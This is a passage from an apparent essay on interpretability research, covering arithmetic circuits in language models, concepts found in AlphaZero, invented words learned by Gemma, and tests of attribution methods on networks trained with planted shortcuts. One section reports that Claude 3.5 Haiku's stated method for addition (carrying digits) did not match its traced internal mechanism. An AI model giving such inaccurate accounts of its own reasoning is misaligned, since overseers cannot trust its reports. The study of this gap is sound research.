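Stronger evidence comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, who found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that do much of the work of addition. The neurons fall into groups, and each group calculates the sum on one circle. For 6 + 8, the calculation looks like this:

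| Circle repeats every | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Ablating the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that layer instead left it at 86%. Two of the 28 neurons deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. Ablating just those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, because the large circle on its own doesn't separate 13, 14 and 15 very sharply.

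So at least some of the "heuristics" are pieces of an organised calculation. Nikankin and colleagues may still be partly right. They studied four operations, and about 45% of the neurons for each were unique to it. The circles explain addition best. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same activity. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also warns that exact calculation and heuristics can coexist in one model.

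Small design choices also affect what a network learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many language models represent numbers as circles, but that in models trained only on addition, whether circles appeared depended on how numbers were split into tokens. Models that had to write the answer as several tokens developed circles, while models that wrote it as a single token could add in more than one way, and whether they developed circles varied with the training procedure. An explanation that is right for one model could therefore be wrong for another that adds just as well.

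### When the obvious circle is the wrong one

Feucht and colleagues mainly studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months in a circle, from January round to December. Given what researchers knew about modular addition, the natural guess was that the model moves six steps around that circle to February.

Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons as for ordinary sums, and it represents the numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The guess that it would use a circle with a period of 12, to match the months of the year, was wrong.

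The researchers confirmed this by copying the relevant activity from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, which the model then tended to answer with 14. Across such tests, it gave either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 too high more than 60% of the time. It never answered with a month. Even when the activity came from month questions that the model had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it produced the correct sum (30 in that example) in 63% of tests. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into the right month.

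The account is incomplete. The researchers had to make the signals ten times their normal size to change the model's answer by adjusting the circles directly, and they didn't study how 14 becomes February. The results also come from one fairly small model. But they are enough to reject the 12-month circle as the place where the addition happens, even though that circle exists in the network and experts had good reasons to believe it explained the addition.

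### Claude's method and Claude's description

Language models can also describe how they reached an answer, and for addition, researchers can compare that description with the mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95.

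When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Most people would give the same explanation. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying.

The researchers tested the path for final digits by swapping features. Some of the same features were active on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which Claude correctly dated to 1995. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the model was in effect adding 36 to that year. When the researchers replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The result is impressive because nobody had presented the citation as a sum.

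Lindsey and colleagues do not say what percentage of Claude's addition the two paths explain. Their method replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation, and they found it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. If so, its description is close to method E, since it supplies the expected explanation whatever the mechanism. Someone scoring the carrying explanation for plausibility would give it the highest score.

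The real mechanism is partly familiar, though. Like many people, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits, and people also estimate totals when they want a rough answer. The unfamiliar part is doing both at once and combining the results to get an exact answer.

### Patterns in images that people cannot see

The gap between people and networks can be much wider with images. A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier change its answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers respond to these changes because the changes contain patterns that help to predict the label. Many researchers had regarded such adversarial examples as glitches.

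Their experiment used small photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered each one slightly so that an existing classifier would mistake it for a particular other kind, then relabelled it to match the mistake. To a person, every new label was wrong. For example, all the pictures of dogs might be labelled "horse", though they still plainly showed dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this collection of altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If it had learned what people see, it would have called dogs horses. It was right about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have used the tiny alterations to learn patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. They call these patterns "non-robust features" because they are useful for prediction but a slight change can reverse them.

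They also concluded that if a classifier relies on patterns people can't see, an interpretability method restricted to explanations people find meaningful may hide part of what the classifier uses. To get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful, developers would have to train the classifier differently.

Later work limited the claim. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 how to make adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern, so some of them are just glitches. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks that learn from images without labels. This suggests that these features depend partly on how people train classifiers and are not simply real patterns that human eyes miss.

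The original experiment still shows that a network can learn from patterns its users can't see, but not what those patterns are or how much ordinary classifiers depend on them. In the work on addition, by contrast, researchers can state the calculation and predict the result of changing it.

### Mechanisms that people recognise

Some mechanisms are close to what a person would guess. The induction head finds the last time the current word appeared and predicts what came after it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that such heads drive much of language models' ability to pick up patterns from a prompt, though the causal evidence was strongest for small models.

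The circuit for indirect objects is nearly as natural. To finish the earlier sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, GPT-2 small has to choose between the two names. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the choice to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to reduce attention to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary". When the researchers replaced activity outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept about 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

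Even someone who correctly guessed this circuit's general method would not have predicted all of its parts. Some heads made the correct answer less likely, and some backup heads took over when the researchers ablated the heads that normally copy the name.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has some recognisable mechanisms. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues replaced those features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the one through Texas, so the explanation people would expect was correct but incomplete.

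In one case, the model worked more like a person than the researchers expected. They had set out to show that Claude writes rhyming poetry without planning ahead. Instead, they found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. A low agreement score would have been misleading here too, this time because the experts expected too little of the model.

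We can't infer from these examples what share of mechanisms is familiar, because researchers choose tasks they understand, look for steps they can name, and publish the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample. Nikankin and colleagues say their heuristic types reflect patterns people can identify, and the neurons they couldn't classify had no clear pattern. If familiar mechanisms are easier to find, the published cases will make networks look more human than they are.

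### Unexpected but understandable

People who had never heard of the pizza algorithm would not have proposed it, and Zhong and colleagues call it "less intuitive, but comprehensible". It would have scored badly for agreement with intuition beforehand. But once people have seen the midpoints and lines, they understand the mechanism well enough to predict that a network with only one circle will fail on 10 + 4.

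The same is true of Llama's month calculation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the research by Feucht and colleagues, acknowledges that using several circles for one number probably seems alien. But splitting a quantity into repeating waves is a standard mathematical technique that long predates neural networks. The rest of the explanation (turn August into 8, add 6, turn 14 back into a month) is easier for most people to follow than the rotating circle that specialists expected.

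An agreement score measures how well an explanation matches what people would have said before they learned how the network works. It can't distinguish a mechanism that is new to them from one they could never understand. The surprising mechanisms found so far for addition have been ones people could understand, although researchers would have had trouble reporting any that weren't. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found may be harder to understand, since researchers can know that a network uses a pattern without being able to describe it, and some of the patterns may correspond to concepts people have no words for.

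## Whether concepts that only machines use can be found and taught

People have a set of concepts, H, and a particular model uses a set of concepts, M. Some concepts are in both sets, such as "Texas", which Claude has features for. Others are only in H, such as embarrassment, which a chess program presumably has no concept of. M − H is the set of concepts that the model uses and people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) illustrates M − H with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was very strong, and neither Lee nor the commentators had expected it.

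M − H shrinks as people learn. The pizza algorithm was outside H until researchers worked it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore set apart a smaller class of "alien concepts", which nobody could effectively translate into human terms. They conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Under the strong form of their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", people could understand everything important to a model's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most things". Both forms apply only to intelligences within some class of complexity, which they leave for others to define.

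Interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle to be true. If a model made most of its decisions with alien concepts, researchers could still measure and alter its activity, but any explanation in human terms would be incomplete or wrong. The field's need for the principle isn't evidence that it's true, however, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for its truth. The weak form would also offer little reassurance if the behaviour people couldn't understand included the model's most dangerous decisions.

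### Why familiar concepts keep turning up

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) begins by counting the distinctions a network could make. A network with only ten on–off units has 1,024 possible internal states. Any group of those states is a possible distinction, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ distinctions, a number with 309 digits. Hardly any have a short description, and if there were infinitely many states, some would have no finite description. But as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, nearly all of these distinctions are arbitrary groupings that no network would use, so we can't infer from this count what trained models contain.

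Pierucci and colleagues make a more useful point about sampling. Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts, such as places, sentiment and refusal. This may be because models mostly use such concepts, or because the methods mostly search for them. Probes need labels that somebody has thought of, and researchers commonly judge even sparse autoencoder features by whether they can name them. They compare the puzzle to Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe.

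The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found "many strong correspondences" between human chess concepts and the program's internal activity, so this is evidence that different learners can arrive at the same concepts. But a search for human concepts can't reveal how much else the program uses.

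Such a search could make a model's concepts seem more familiar to people than they are. Suppose a model relies on 1,000 concepts, 700 of them familiar. A method that detects 90% of the familiar concepts and 10% of the others will report 630 familiar concepts and 30 unfamiliar ones, so about 95% of its findings will be familiar. An unbiased method would give the same percentage for a model in which 950 of the 1,000 concepts were familiar.

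To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to choose what to study without regard to its meaning. They could rank parts of the network's activity by how much ablating each one changes the output, take a random sample of the important ones, and only then ask people to interpret them. They could also ablate everything except the concepts they can name. If the model still worked normally, the parts they removed would matter little.

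Mahner and colleagues' study of vision networks came close to the first test. Raters mostly couldn't make sense of the dimensions that few networks shared, but those dimensions were no less important than the others. This suggests that a search for shared or nameable concepts would miss a lot. It doesn't show that the unnamed dimensions are alien, because raters saw only the top photographs for each.

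Pierucci and colleagues propose three conditions for a candidate alien concept, which they call a "xeno-representation". Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly, altering it must change the model's computation or behaviour, and attempts to describe it must give weak or inconsistent results even though the structure stays stable. They recommend comparing each alteration with random alterations of the same size, and confirming its effects on data not used to find the structure. They have not yet found a xeno-representation, and all their examples are hypothetical.

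The third condition is the weak one. A direction that mixed two familiar concepts, such as legal contracts and rain, could be stable and affect the output, and every attempt to label it could fail, but it would not be alien. Failure to describe something may also reflect only the describer's limits. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

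They also expect language models to share many concepts with people, because the models learn mostly from human writing. One reason to return to AlphaZero is that it learned without any human examples, which makes it a better place to look for M − H.

### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program that explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where versions of AlphaZero from two points in its training disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one. These positions therefore probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late.

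For each position, the search produces a sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers and several that it rejects. Let *z*⁺ be the network's internal activity at one step of the preferred sequence, and *z*⁻ its activity at the same step of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a direction *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, meaning that the preferred sequence always had at least as much of whatever *v* stands for. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries, since they wanted each concept to contain nothing superfluous.

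The method doesn't require anyone to name a concept, but it still relies on the human assumptions that a single concept motivates each plan and that the network represents that concept as a direction. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss concepts that take other forms.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports a positive control that used a similar procedure to find concepts chess players had already labelled. On positions not used in the search, the directions it found satisfied the required inequalities 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board and 92% for strategic themes, but only 76% for concepts taken from another chess program, Stockfish. Strengthening a theme's direction inside the network could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so at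 least some of the directions affected its choice of move.

The search for new concepts produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

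The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter measures what people play rather than what they know, so it could keep an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get the chance to use.

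### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. Each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

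| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average improvement was statistically significant. A cruder check that treats each of the ten changes as a coin toss is less decisive, because chance alone would produce eight or more improvements about 5% of the time.

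For example, in one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opposing king's shelter. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In some continuations, that small weakness justified a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before teaching and two of four afterwards.

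Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster. Pierucci and colleagues wouldn't count this combination as alien, since they point out that people can understand a mermaid by combining concepts they already have. The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn part of M − H, but it doesn't show whether AlphaZero has concepts they could never learn. The five concepts on which players failed to improve may have been harder, but each round had about four puzzles, so luck could also explain the result.

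A more serious weakness is that the grandmasters, unlike the student network, had no control. Nobody showed a second group of players random positions from AlphaZero's games and gave them the same final test. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for moves that seem unnatural. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters routinely search for such moves anyway. AlphaZero is also much stronger than any human player, so anything that improved the grandmasters' chess would have brought their moves closer to AlphaZero's, even if they hadn't learned the intended concept.

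The players may also have learned more than the test measured. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect these players had learned the concept but fell back on strategies they knew better.

### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters can learn from examples without names for the concepts, because chess players already train on puzzles. In other fields, people may need words for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing these words. Researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that this name encourages people to assume the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment, while a new word would remind them to look for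 differences. They grant that it might be possible to describe any concept at length in ordinary language, but think this would be too clumsy, like having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one.

Their method adds an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer.

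In one experiment, the researchers tried to train a new word to capture what Google's small model Gemma treats as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each prompt, and the word was trained on the contrast between the highest and lowest scorers. The researchers then asked for a tiramisu recipe and specified an "extremely not good" answer, with the new word in place of "good". Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Its lowest-scored answers were often refusals, so the new word had captured something specific about the model's standard that few people would have guessed from "good". The effect on scores was modest, however. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" prompts and 3.2 for "extremely not good" prompts.

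In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven kinds of answer and asked Gemma what the words meant. They checked its descriptions by "plug-in evaluation", in which they replaced the new word in a prompt with the description and looked at whether Gemma still behaved the same way. The score is

share of gap closed = (result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour)

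For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A description that brought the average down to 2.0 would close 40.9 of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 98%. A score above 100% means the answers went further than the training examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
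| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, usually worked well. The single words were less effective but more surprising. In an early informal test, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. "Give me a lack answer" means little to a person, but it reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained that model on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". Anyone scoring the explanation for plausibility would have rejected "lack" despite its effect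 on both models.

This still falls short of discovering a machine-only concept. The researchers chose the seven kinds of answer themselves, and brevity is a human idea, so they found an unfamiliar label for a concept people already have. Some of the odd synonyms may also be left over from training, because each new word began with the embedding of an existing one. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical".

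Plug-in evaluation also tests only behaviour, and two prompts can produce short answers through different mechanisms. Hewitt and colleagues had already said in their proposal that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They said they would judge a word by whether it helps people and models communicate.

### Agreement after learning

The chess study suggests that researchers could make better use of human agreement by teaching people the concept in an explanation, then testing whether they predict the model's behavior more accurately on new cases. People who have learned the pizza algorithm can make more accurate predictions of this kind.

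Such a test needs a comparison group, because people may improve just from practice:

benefit of the concept = improvement after learning it − improvement after studying unrelated examples

The grandmasters improved by 22 percentage points. If a second group had studied random AlphaZero positions and improved by 15 points, only 7 points of the gain would be due to the concepts.

This criterion can distinguish the two imaginary methods from earlier, as long as the test uses cases that people initially get wrong. Method E gives them the explanation they already believed, so they keep making the same mistakes. Method T usually gives them the true explanation, which should correct their predictions. On familiar cases, people would predict well with either method. The chess puzzles were suitable because some of the best players in the world initially got three-quarters of them wrong.

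The result depends on who is learning and for how long. A beginner would probably gain nothing from AlphaZero's concepts, and the grandmasters might have done better with another month of study. When people fail to learn, the explanation may be false, the teaching may be poor, or the concept may be alien. An accurate explanation of an alien concept would score zero, just as it would if people judged it by intuition. Researchers could then only locate the structure and measure what happens when they alter it, as Pierucci and colleagues recommend.

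People can also learn a convincing but wrong concept. For example, the scanner that adds the timestamp the X-ray network relies on might also produce slightly darker pictures, and someone might teach doctors that the network responds to darkness. If the two cues go together in 95% of images, the doctors would predict the network correctly 95% of the time and feel that they understand it. In a test with 40 images, they would make about two mistakes, which they could easily put down to chance. On images edited to contain only one of the two cues, they would be wrong every time.

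The final test therefore has to include cases where rival explanations predict different things, and intervening on the model is a good way to create them. In chess, researchers could strengthen a newly taught concept inside AlphaZero, as Schut and colleagues did with familiar themes, and ask the grandmasters which move AlphaZero would now choose. Strengthening the concept far enough would probably make AlphaZero choose bad moves. Only players who had learned the concept, rather than just become better at finding good moves, should be able to predict the bad ones.

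## Tests of attribution methods on models with known shortcuts

Researchers can test whether a saliency map describes a network by changing the network but not the image. A faithful method should then produce a different map, whereas a method that always returns the explanation people expect would produce the same one. Tests like this rank attribution methods without human judgments of the maps. If people would rank the methods in the same order, agreement with human intuition is an easy substitute for ground truth. Otherwise, researchers who rely on it will sometimes choose the wrong method.

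### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this kind. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers learned in training, with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until every layer was random. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. This network memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

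Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed. Like other gradient methods, it works backwards from the network's output to the image, but it sets negative values to zero on the way, which produces crisp pictures. Its map of a junco, a small bird, hardly changed as the researchers randomised one block of layers after another. In the label test, its maps changed but still covered most of the digit, so a viewer would probably have accepted them.

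Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value both had mixed results. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of 0, so they score 0 whatever the gradient is. The map therefore has the shape of the digit even if the gradients are random. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but someone looking only at the brightness of the map would still have seen the digit.

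An edge detector's output can look like an explanation for a similar reason. The label names an object, which usually has the clearest outline in the picture, and people expect the network to respond to that object. A program that traces outlines will mark what they expect without using a network. Of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like an edge detector's.

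Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the sanity check's result depends on the task. When an image contains only a digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network's map should highlight it because the digit determines the correct answer. The two maps could therefore match even if the method were faithful.

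They designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a particular group. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed, as simple gradients did.

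Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method which ignores the network is useless for finding its faults, but they argue that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is mainly example maps, though it is compatible with the original result. Whether Guided Backpropagation responds to the network seems to depend on what the network has learned to do. Its map for an ordinary digit looked much the same for a random network and for one trained to name digits, but clearly changed for a network trained to detect whether half the digit was missing.

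### Making a network depend on a planted cue

A randomisation test can expose a method whose output doesn't depend on the network, but it doesn't show whether the other methods highlight the features the network uses. To test that, researchers need a network that they know relies on a particular shortcut. Stamping a watermark on every photograph of one bird species doesn't guarantee this, because the network could still classify the photographs by the birds themselves.

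Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this with label reassignment. Take photographs of two similar species, A and B. For each photograph, keep the original label with probability *r* and otherwise switch it. Then stamp a watermark on every photograph whose new label is A. A network that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

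max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the new labels are random and the bird gives no information about them. A network that reaches 95% accuracy on a reasonably large set of new images must be using the watermark. If *r* is 0.8, a network could reach 80% using the bird alone, and only accuracy above that would show that it used the watermark.

Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark was flawed because it lacked this safeguard. In 2020, another team led by Julius Adebayo had trained networks on pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Because the networks did well on backgrounds alone, the team concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. A faithful method could therefore have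 been marked wrong for highlighting the animal. Here too, researchers' expectations had shaped the answer key, but this time they expected the network to rely on a shortcut.

A network can also use the absence of a cue. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the network can tell them apart by checking only the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted attribution to a region as correct if an alteration could have appeared there in either class.

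Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that a network may learn only part of what researchers plant. They trained one on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre. Their solution was to skip training and set the weights by hand. One of their networks finds the dominant colour in an image by counting pixels. For each colour it has three detectors, *I*_R, *I*_G and *I*_B, which output 1 if a pixel has exactly the right amount of red, green or blue, and 0 otherwise. It then computes

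ReLU(*I*_R + *I*_G + *I*_B − 2)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 only if all three match. The researchers therefore know that every pixel of the chosen colours matters, and that pixels of the same colour matter equally. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in colour.

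A hand-built network gives certain ground truth, but it may not resemble the trained networks that people want to explain. The objection that a trained network may use only part of the altered region barely weakens Zhou and colleagues' main result. They measured the share of a map's total attribution that fell inside that region. When *r* is 0.5, nothing outside the region can help the network, so the right share is close to 100% whichever part of the region the network uses. The objection is more serious for tests that require a map to cover the whole cue.

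### How well the methods found it

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of easily confused bird species. Each network's training images had one of five alterations:

- blurring around the edges
- a darkened centre
- a stripe with shifted colours
- a stripe with random pixels
- a watermark reading "IMG" and four digits

Seventy per cent of the networks reached over 95% accuracy. The researchers tested five attribution methods on those networks: simple gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

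SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have placed 40% there and a perfect method 100%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score. The other 31% of its attribution went to parts of the image that couldn't have helped the network.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so an attribution map could mislead people about why a network had given a negative answer. Most methods' scores for the altered region did not rise steadily as the networks learned to depend on that region during training. The clearest exception was SHAP with watermarks, but it did better on large watermarks than on small ones. None of the methods reliably found cues that are hard to see, which are the ones people most need help finding.

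Simple gradients easily found the coloured squares in Bang and colleagues' experiment, but those were small, bright cues in a corner. The bird results are a better guide to how these methods handle cues such as blur or a slight change of colour.

### Shortcuts in text

Zhou and colleagues also altered beer reviews so that the label depended only on whether the articles were "a" or "the". They examined attention weights, which determine how strongly a network draws on each word and which some researchers treat as importance scores. The network could predict the label only from the articles, and it was over 97% accurate. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

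The choice of attribution method matters at least as much for text as for images. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) includes a film review containing the name "Eastwood". One common method ranked that word as the most important, two ranked it as the least important and a fourth put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names wouldn't know which method to trust.

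Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut, using the invented words "#0" and "#1", to find out which methods to trust. In the single-token type, the presence of one of these words determines the label. In the token-in-context type, it determines the label only if a third invented word is also present. In the ordered-pair type, both words are present and their order determines the label. The last two types imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where no single word gives the answer.

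They added examples with the shortcut to three ordinary datasets, making each 20% larger. Networks trained on the mixture had to be almost perfect on a test set in which only the shortcut determined the labels (all scored at least 99.7%). Networks trained on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same test set (all scored 50%). Together, these checks show that the networks trained on the mixture had learned the shortcut and that nothing else in the texts could have produced their scores.

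The models tested were an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and BERT, an early transformer. The table gives results for short film reviews. Each figure is the share of the shortcut's words that the method ranked first for the single-token type, or in the top two for the others.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
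|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The first two methods swap ranks between the networks. On BERT, gradient length was the best method in the study, scoring 0.99 or more in seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it shows how strongly a word affects the answer but not in which direction.

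Small details also mattered, such as how the researcher reduced each word's gradient to a single score. These networks represent a word as a list of numbers, so its gradient is a list too. Gradient length measures the overall size of that list. Averaging the numbers instead lets positive and negative values cancel, and this lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

A ranking based on ground truth holds only for the type of network and shortcut that produced it. All three methods would have looked excellent on the LSTM if the test had covered only single tokens in film reviews. On a dataset of toxic comments, gradient length scored 0.37 even for single tokens. BERT is far smaller than current language models, so a laboratory would need to repeat the test on its own model before relying on gradient length.

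### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In all these tests, the researchers knew the shortcut and checked whether a map highlighted it. But someone inspecting an unfamiliar network has to notice that something is wrong without knowing what. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

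They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they planted a cue in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the network switched to the cue's class. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they treated it as a shortcut network. If it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class, they treated it as normal.

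They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are their results for hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag network's map and the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
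| Blur network's map and the blur's true location | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
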